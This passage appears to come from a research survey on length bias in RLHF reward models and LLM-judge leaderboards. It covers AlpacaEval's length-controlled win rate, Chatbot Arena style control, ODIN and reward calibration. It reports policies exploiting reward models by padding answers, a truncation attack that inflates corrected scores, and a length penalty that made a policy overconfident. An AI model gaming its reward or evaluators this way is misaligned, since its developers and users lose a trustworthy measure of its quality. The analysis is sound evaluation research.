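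Most chat prompts have no checkable answer, so a reward model can't hold correctness fixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead use human preference as the target, which allows extra length where people find it useful but also accepts any bias people have. They retrained reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not originally favoured those features more than people did. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so that benchmark would not have revealed the overcorrection.

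Lamparth and colleagues define overcorrection as a drop in the trained policy's true quality with no change in other biases. By that definition, the GSM8K test can't establish that the newer reward models are overcorrected, because Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of them. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy against the leading Skywork model with an added length penalty, its answers became shorter but also overconfident.

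## Length-controlled evaluation as a correction

Researchers can also correct for length after training, by adjusting the scores they use to compare models. The judge models behind automatic leaderboards favour longer answers, so a policy that learned to exploit length in training also scores higher on them.

AlpacaEval is the best known of these leaderboards. It grew out of AlpacaFarm and uses the same 805 instructions. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The evaluated model and the baseline answer every instruction, and the judge gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

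### What the judge rewards

The 0.96 correlation between win rate and unique tokens that Park and colleagues cite comes from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang and colleagues, 2023). Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama on a range of instruction datasets and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Win rates ran from 3.2% to 70.5%, and models that used more distinct tokens per answer almost always did better.

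The figure is correct, but it doesn't measure length bias directly. None of these models had gone through preference training, so their answer lengths came from the fine-tuning data. The lowest-scoring models were trained on traditional language-processing tasks, and their replies were probably too brief to be useful. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 judged answers on token count alone.

In another comparison from the same paper, GPT-4 gave a higher win rate to a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT outputs (48.6%) than to a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data (43.4%). But human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

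AlpacaEval's designers did not originally control for length because, in the data they analysed, people also tended to prefer longer answers. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), once developers began competing on the leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference far more than a person's. The paper introduced the length correction now in common use.

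### Predicting the result at equal length

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$q(y=1)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

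Here $q(y=1)$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers answer $z_m$ from model $m$ to answer $z_b$ from baseline $b$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The $\theta$ values measure the overall strength of the two models. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much the judge's preferences in this comparison depend on length. The term $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values set how much that difficulty affects the result.

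The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, then applies tanh, a function that flattens at −1 and 1. The first standard deviation of extra length contributes 0.76 times $\phi_{m,b}$, while the second adds only another 0.20. This builds in the assumption that extra length brings diminishing returns.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the regression to all models on the leaderboard together, with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ fixed at 1, to estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction.
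2. Keep those difficulties and fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard then leaves the existing scores unchanged.
3. Set the length term to zero and predict the judge's preference for every instruction.
4. Average the predictions:

$$\mathrm{winrate}^{LC}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

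Suppose, with invented coefficients, that $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.4$, $\phi_{m,b}=1$ and $\psi_m-\psi_b=0.5$, and that the standard deviation of the length differences is 600 characters. The model answers three instructions, and each answer is longer than the baseline's.

| Instruction difficulty $\gamma_x$ | Extra characters | Length term | Other terms | Prediction with length | Prediction without length |
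|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 300 | 0.46 | −0.9 | 39% | 29% |
| 0 | 600 | 0.76 | −0.4 | 59% | 40% |
| 1 | 900 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 73% | 52% |
| Average | | | | 57% | 41% |

The model appears to beat the baseline, with a win rate of 57%, but its length-controlled win rate is 41%.

The length-controlled score still behaves like a win rate, unlike simpler corrections that divide by length. A baseline compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 41% into 59%.

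### Tests of the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a developer could raise the score through length alone. They prompted models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible, then compared the scores with those from the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Win rate | Concise prompt | Ordinary prompt | Verbose prompt | Verbose minus concise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
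| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.4 |
| | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 10.9 |
| | Length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 13.8 |
| | Length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 15.2 |
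| | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Raw | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% | 5.4 |
| | Length-controlled | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 6.2 |

Before the correction, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise Claude 2.1 from level with the June 2023 GPT-4 to well above it. Across models, the correction reduced the standard deviation of the three scores, as a share of their average, from 25% to 10%.

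The improvement is uneven, however. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and verbose scores shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. For the June 2023 GPT-4, the gap only fell from 14 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 it grew slightly. The correction raised these models' scores overall, so a gap of the same size is smaller relative to the scores. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be brief will sometimes leave out something useful.

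Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a finer test in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write answers in five length ranges, and the judge compared each set with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, which average 364 words.

| Average length (words) | 146 | 355 | 541 | 708 | 913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 20.7% | 47.3% | 62.6% | 71.2% | 67.0% |
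| Length-controlled win rate | 43.8% | 47.4% | 51.0% | 54.3% | 36.2% |

If length were the only difference between the sets, a perfect correction would give a 50% win rate at every length. The controlled scores are much flatter than the raw ones up to about 700 words, but they still rise with length. At 913 words even the raw win rate falls, so this judge's preference for length has a limit. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

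The most quoted evidence for the correction is its agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across the 38 models that appear on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also favour long answers, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge by calling the Arena a silver standard. Closer agreement with the Arena therefore suggests that GPT-4 gives length more weight than people do, but not that the corrected score is free of length bias.

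They also compared two simpler corrections that others had proposed. A length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Score | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across the three prompts | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
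|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column describes an attack on the correction. A developer keeps the answers that clearly beat the baseline at similar length and cuts all the others to a few characters. Every loss now coincides with a very short answer, so the regression attributes the losses to brevity and predicts a high win rate at equal length. Truncating GPT-4's answers in this way gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but a controlled one of 25.9%. To limit this effect, the final version penalises large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. Anyone who read the answers would notice the truncation, but the difficulty of telling whether an answer lost because it was short or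 because it was worse also affects models that nobody has manipulated.

### Open models after the correction

The correction changed the standing of several open models that had seemed to rival the best commercial ones. These are some of the results on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
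| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6% | 38.1% | +8 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat (open) | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% | +5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, DPO and best-of-16 (open) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual's Mistral, KTO (open) | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Yi 34B Chat with PairRM (open) | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |

By raw win rate, Snorkel's version of Mistral led Claude 3 Opus by almost 6 points and GPT-4 by 11. After correcting for length, it trailed Claude 3 Opus by 10 points and GPT-4 by 8. Among high-scoring models, the ones that fell furthest in rank were open models trained on preferences, with methods such as DPO, KTO (a related method that learns from separate good and bad examples) or PairRM, a model that ranks answers.

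The open Qwen model gained five places, so openness itself was not the cause. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, writes long answers of about 2,050 characters, so the correction tends to raise models that write less and lower models that write more. Dubois and colleagues say the results are consistent with open models having exploited the leaderboard's length bias. The developers need not have done this deliberately, since training against a biased reward model would have the same effect.

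The open models still showed gains. Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca, which matches answers by length instead of adjusting statistically, to test Ai2's Tülu 2 before and after DPO. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a baseline answer in each of five length ranges, and the judge compared the model's answer with the baseline from the same range.

| Tülu 2 | Raw: before DPO | Raw: after DPO | Matched: before DPO | Matched: after DPO |
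|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| 13B | 4.4% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 13.2% |
| 70B | 7.3% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 17.9% |

In percentage points, between 68% and 84% of DPO's improvement remains when response lengths match. But a three-point gain is a larger relative improvement for a model starting at 3.6% than for one starting at 5.8%. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for this, only 53% to 67% remains. On either scale, DPO improved these models beyond the effect of length, but it also made their responses considerably longer. This is consistent with the smaller DPO experiments described earlier.

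### When length carries the quality

The regression treats length and quality as separate, additive terms. But the sentences that make an answer longer may also be what makes it better. Dubois and colleagues' correction uses only the character count, so it removes the effect of those sentences along with the effect of padding.

Hu and colleagues instead model an answer's quality as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy. It generally grows with length, but padding an answer with repetition doesn't increase it.

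They tested the two components separately with GPT-4 Turbo as both writer and judge. Repeating the model's own answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate against the original fell below 50%. Biased, illogical, toxic or rambling answers with similar information mass also lost, while answers prompted to be logical did better than the originals. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

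So the judge was responding to more than the number of words. The experiments support the general division into desirability and information better than they support the exact formula, because the prompts that change desirability could easily change other things too. Calling the second component information also doesn't show that readers need it. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words on whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a short reply.

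The same researchers recruited 25 experts in language models to judge answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote under three prompts. The first asked for concise answers, the second for detailed ones, and the third for rich detail, relevance and logical order. The third prompt raised the model's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

| Prompt | People's votes | Judge, raw win rate | Judge, length-controlled | People's votes, matched length |
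|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The raw win rate is within about five points of the human votes in every row, while the length-controlled win rate is up to 24 points away. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate has inherent problems, but this comparison is unfair because that metric estimates the result at equal length and is not meant to predict votes on answers of unequal length. The last column is a better test. The length-controlled figure differs from it by six points for concise answers and two for detailed ones, and is almost ten points too low for the third set.

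The same test shows a more serious error with other models. For concise answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, the length-controlled win rate was 18 and 22 points higher than the win rate from human votes at matched length. The likely reason is the ambiguity that the truncation attack exploits. A model told to be concise writes less than the baseline almost every time, so the length term barely varies between instructions. The regression therefore has little information for determining whether answers lose because they are short or because they are poor. If it attributes too much to length, the corrected win rate overstates the quality of the answers, much as a reward model can overcorrect for length.

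The corrected score can still be manipulated through response length. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey word limits, then varied the limits. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% with no change to its weights. That six-point range is about the gap between the original Llama 3 8B Instruct and the larger Mistral Medium on the leaderboard, and it is larger than the differences between many of the preference-training methods that researchers have ranked by this score. Some of the variation may be a real effect of length on quality, but a small gain in length-controlled win rate is still weak evidence for a new method.

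Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, argue that there is no single correct length for an answer to a prompt such as one asking for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff. They instead state a word limit in each prompt. They set the limit to the length of the shortest answer from three leading models and use that answer as the baseline. A model loses automatically if its answer exceeds the limit. Otherwise, a judge compares its answer with the baseline.

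This removes the incentive to write more, but it measures answer quality and compliance with the limit together. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts and won 29% overall, while Llama 3 70B Instruct exceeded it on 10% and won 38.5%. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama about 43%. These last two figures cover different prompts, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of Llama's overall lead came from staying within the limit more often.

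### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes need a correction too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry regression that turns votes into model scores:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(s_A-s_B+\sum_k c_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\mathrm{normalize}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\Big)$$

$s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $f_{k,A}$ and $f_{k,B}$ are the amounts of style feature $k$ in their answers, and $c_k$ is the feature's effect on the vote. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Dividing the difference by the total makes it proportional, so 20 extra tokens give a value of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

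AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas the Arena fits one set of style coefficients to all the votes. A developer therefore can't shift the Arena's correction much by truncating one model's answers.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
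| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The formatting coefficients are much larger when length is left out, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text.

The rankings nevertheless show why controlling length alone isn't enough:

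| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 2 (open) | 16 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

Claude 3 Opus rose only two places when the regression controlled for length, but eight when it controlled for formatting. Of the two open models in the table, Mistral Large 2 rose three places with both controls and Llama 3.1 405B kept its rank, while two small commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell five and 12 places. (LMSYS describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but with both controls it rises only on hard prompts, from fourth to third.) Open models' losses on AlpacaEval therefore reflect how particular models were trained,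 and don't show that open models in general depend more on style.

Style control has the same weakness as the AlpacaEval regression because it relies on observed votes. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where writing out the steps makes the answer both longer and more likely to be correct. The regression may then attribute some of the improvement to length. To separate the effects of style and content properly, researchers would have to vary style at random while holding content fixed.

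In 2025 the group added emojis and tone to its list of features. According to Arena's post on the change, a Gemini model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, winning 54% of votes, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. In those cases the tone was part of the task, so a correction that treats it only as style removes some real quality from the score.

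Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after this change, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama result had already caused a dispute. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model had been customised for human preference. They added the publicly released version to the leaderboard separately. A high score for the experimental version was therefore poor evidence about the model researchers could download.

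### Judge preferences and factual accuracy

A score corrected for length and formatting can still fail to reflect factual errors. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions with a GPT-4 judge. They asked the judge to rate each answer on five criteria as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the style ratings correlated with the overall ratings at 0.999, completeness at 0.96, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11.

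These correlations don't prove that style causes the overall rating, because one judge gave both and its general impression could have influenced every criterion. Editing the answers is a more direct test. The researchers rewrote the answers of their best-scoring model in several ways and measured how much of its score it lost:

| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
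| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Adding a wrong fact to every answer lowered the model's score far less than shortening the answers did. The two edits differ in size, since one false statement leaves most of an answer intact while compression changes all of it. Even so, few users would prefer a serious error in every answer to a short reply.

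Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench to compare judge preferences with more objective results. It combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and all of its questions have known answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three datasets, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback.

| Fine-tuning data | Change after DPO: knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
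|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

In every case, the Arena-Hard score rose, by up to 23 points, and world knowledge fell. The changes in instruction following are smaller than the margins of error. The only sizeable gain on an objective measure was the Magpie model's gain in safety. These Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, so we can't tell from the table how much of the rise would remain if they were. The falls in knowledge are small, but a length correction would not remove them.

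The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that judge preferences do not correlate with concrete measures. Across the eight leading models it compares, Arena-Hard scores correlate with two collections of objective tests, LiveBench and HELM, at 0.51 and 0.40, while human votes on Chatbot Arena correlate with them at 0.65 and 0.68. With only eight models, none of these correlations differs significantly from zero, so they can't establish whether the judge is a worse guide to accuracy than human voters are.

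Feuer and colleagues recommend that researchers use benchmarks with known answers to test any claim of general improvement. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use length-controlled scores, but some of the ones described earlier also report formatting, average token counts or tests of precise instruction following. Reporting length separately is useful even when the score is corrected for it, because a policy's length-controlled win rate can improve while its answers keep getting longer, as happened with SimPO.

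## Corrections during training and the biases that replace length

A length-controlled win rate adjusts the evaluation score for length but doesn't make the policy's answers any shorter. To stop the policy from padding its answers, researchers have to change how it is trained. The length penalty in DPO and the adjustments to PPO change the loss or the training run. Other methods correct the reward model, and researchers can use the corrected scores with any training algorithm.

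### Separate scores for length and quality

If labellers tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model with a single score has to build that tendency into the reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), at Nvidia and the University of Maryland, gave the reward model two scores in *ODIN*, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). Both come from the same network, which differs from an ordinary reward model only in its last layer. The sum of the two scores has to fit the labels:

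$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A second loss pushes the two scores apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_L=\big|\rho(r^Q,\mathrm{len})\big|-\rho(r^L,\mathrm{len})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with answer length over a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third term keeps the weights behind the two scores orthogonal. When a label favours the longer of two equally good answers, the length score can account for the preference without any change to the quality score. The researchers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score alone.

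They tested this with Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and 22,065 human-labelled examples from the OpenAssistant dataset. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Splitting the test pairs by which answer was longer gives a less flattering picture:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when the rejected answer is longer |
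|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still chose the longer one more often than not. This is possible despite the near-zero correlation between score and length because that correlation is measured across a batch of answers to many prompts. The score can still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training.

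The researchers trained many policies with each method and compared the best GPT-4 score each reached at a given average length, rather than reporting a length-controlled win rate. At 210 tokens and above (the starting model averaged 220), ODIN did better than the ordinary reward model with both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax, although the search over settings was larger for the ordinary reward model and included length penalties. Eight college students then compared answers from policies of similar length. They preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested, and by a wider margin at the longer ones. Their instructions listed brevity among the criteria, but matching the lengths limits how much that could have helped ODIN.

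Shen and colleagues had tried a similar division a year earlier with two separate models. Their method, a product of experts, multiplies the scores of a main reward model and a much smaller one, and trains both on the combined score. The small model has 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, both meant to limit it to crude cues. When it predicts a label correctly, the combined loss is low and the main model learns little from that pair. Only the main model then supplies the reward for PPO. In addition, Shen and colleagues used the small model alone as a nearly length-only reward.

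This correction removed between half and 70% of the growth in length:

| Starting model and prompts | Average length before PPO | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, HH-RLHF | 513 | 689 | 586 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| BLOOMZ, HH-RLHF | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| Alpaca, rm-static | 532 | 721 | 617 |
| Llama, rm-static | 473 | 513 | 489 |
| BLOOMZ, rm-static | 494 | 517 | 501 |

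With Alpaca on HH-RLHF, human annotators preferred the corrected policy to ordinary PPO 57% of the time and to the SFT model 54% of the time. This suggests that ordinary PPO's answers were slightly worse than the SFT model's, although the human sample was small. The outside reward model built on GPT-J scored the corrected policies slightly below ordinary PPO in all six settings, but it may itself be biased towards longer answers.

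The two models may not have separated length from quality as cleanly as intended. With BLOOMZ, the small model was about 67% accurate on held-out pairs, within a percentage point of the main model. Either length explains nearly everything the main model learned, or the small model learned a good deal besides length. In the second case, the correction may also have prevented the main model from learning some useful information.

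### Subtracting a length curve afterwards

Both of these methods require training a new reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing one. They assume that a reward is the sum of an unbiased part and a bonus that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(|y|)$$

To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve of reward against length to many scored answers. At each point on the curve, answers of nearly that length get the most weight. The corrected reward is the original reward minus the height of the curve at the answer's length. Suppose 1,000-character answers have an average reward of 2.0 and 500-character answers have an average of 1.2. Before the correction, a 1,000-character answer with a reward of 2.3 beats a 500-character answer with 1.8. After it, their rewards are 0.3 and 0.6, so the shorter answer wins. Correcting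 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

The method also assumes that longer answers are on average no better than shorter ones. Where they are better, subtracting the curve also removes real quality from the reward.

On RewardBench, the correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, and the worst loss was about one point. The 3.11 figure comes from a version that subtracts a fixed penalty per character before subtracting the fitted curve. The penalty alone also raised scores noticeably. Some of the gain probably reflects the benchmark, because the shorter answer is usually correct in RewardBench's maths and Chat Hard pairs. Weakening a preference for length would raise accuracy on those pairs even if the reward model judged content no better.

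The fitted curve removed more of the length preference than the penalty did. On RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.21 with the penalty and to 0.02 with the curve. A fixed penalty works poorly across many reward models because their scores have different scales. A deduction of 0.001 per character can be trivial for one model and excessive for another.

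The training results are stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues used two reward models to rank five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained with DPO on the best and worst answers. Compared with uncorrected rewards, calibrated rewards raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct and about 7 points for Gemma 2 9B, without the usual growth in length. Calibration also reduced the damage to other abilities. With one of the reward models, DPO on uncorrected rewards lowered Gemma's average over eight standard benchmarks from 63.7 to 55.3, and calibration recovered part of that loss.

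### Altered pairs and prompt-dependent length

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Kangwen Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FiMi-RM, which also fits a non-linear curve to the relation between length and reward. A straight-line penalty can't represent a length bonus that levels off for very long answers, as it seemed to with the AlpacaEval judge.

Other methods alter the preference pairs so that length no longer predicts the label. A researcher can vary length while holding content fixed, or do the reverse. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) trains on altered pairs, as does Rc-BT, from *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

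As Lamparth and colleagues describe it, an earlier method of this kind, RRM, pairs prompts with answers written for other prompts and labels those answers as losing. A long, polished answer to the wrong question now loses, which teaches the reward model that length and polish aren't enough. RRM comes with a proof that this removes the influence of such features on the label, provided that the assumed causal diagram is right and an answer to another prompt is always worse. Even if both conditions hold, the policy can still grow wordier. Singhal and colleagues tried a similar augmentation in 2023, and it lowered the correlation between reward and length but lengthened the policy's answers on one of their three datasets.

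*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) treats the right length as dependent on the prompt. This addresses a weakness of using a single curve for every prompt, since 400 words may be padding for a yes-or-no question but barely adequate for an essay.

### Bias substitution

All these methods target length, and their evaluations mainly measure length and overall quality. But a reward model usually has several correlated biases. Lamparth and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania, argue that suppressing one bias can push the policy towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. Researchers had already seen this pattern in image classifiers, where removing one misleading cue can make a model rely more on another.

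When length is penalized, the policy is likely to exploit the reward model's preference for confidence instead. Current reward models already score hedged answers lower than direct ones, and a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" also adds words. Dropping it therefore raises the score from the reward model and reduces the length penalty. This strengthens the incentive to sound certain, even though the reward model treats confidence the same way as before.

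To test for substitution, the group trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps. The reward came from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so $\lambda$ is the number of points deducted per 100 tokens. The researchers trained four policies, differing only in random seed, at each of three values of $\lambda$: 0, 4 and 8. They measured the policies' accuracy on TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions in their own words, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They also asked the policies how confident they were.

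| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Match between confidence and correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | – | no change |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness. Policies trained with the penalty became slightly more confident and much less accurate, and their stated confidence became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Policies trained without the penalty stayed at the starting model's level on confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA, so the penalty caused the change. The correction would have looked successful to a researcher who checked only answer length and MMLU.

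The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm beyond length, but it is less clear that pressure moved from length onto confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points, so most of the new overconfidence comes from the drop in accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen for a more direct reason, such as the policy writing out fewer relevant facts before settling on an answer. The group's definition covers both explanations because it requires only that another unwanted feature changes and that true quality doesn't improve, without requiring a causal link between the changes.

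The penalty in the GRPO experiment subtracts a fixed amount per token, whatever the reward model's preference, whereas ODIN and calibration estimate how much a reward model favours length and remove that amount. Fein and colleagues had found little length preference in the Skywork V2 models on ordinary answers, so deducting 8 points per 100 tokens may have given the policy a strong bias towards short answers that the reward model did not have. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be quite different with other models.

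A correlation between length and another feature identifies a possible substitute for length, but it doesn't show that training will favour that substitute. The same group also examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post, other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt, which suggests that a length penalty might make a policy more sycophantic. In the GRPO experiment, however, the rate at which policies gave way to the user did not change significantly.

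### Why a fixed test set can't detect it

Researchers usually estimate a correction on a fixed collection of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit data, and test it on the same kind of collection. But the correction has to work on the answers a trained policy produces, which are different. If a method measures how strongly reward depends on length in the audit data and subtracts exactly that amount, the remaining dependence in that data is zero by construction. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the correction works on the policy's answers.

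The group proves that a more elaborate test on the audit data would not help. The argument goes as follows:

1. Fix the audit data, the reward model, the correction and the true quality of every answer. Every score that a researcher could compute from the audit data is now fixed too.
2. Change only the reference model from which training starts.
3. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on reward, so a different reference model leads to a different policy.
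4. Choose four reference models for which the same correction leads to four different outcomes. The audit scores are identical in all four cases, so they can't tell the outcomes apart.

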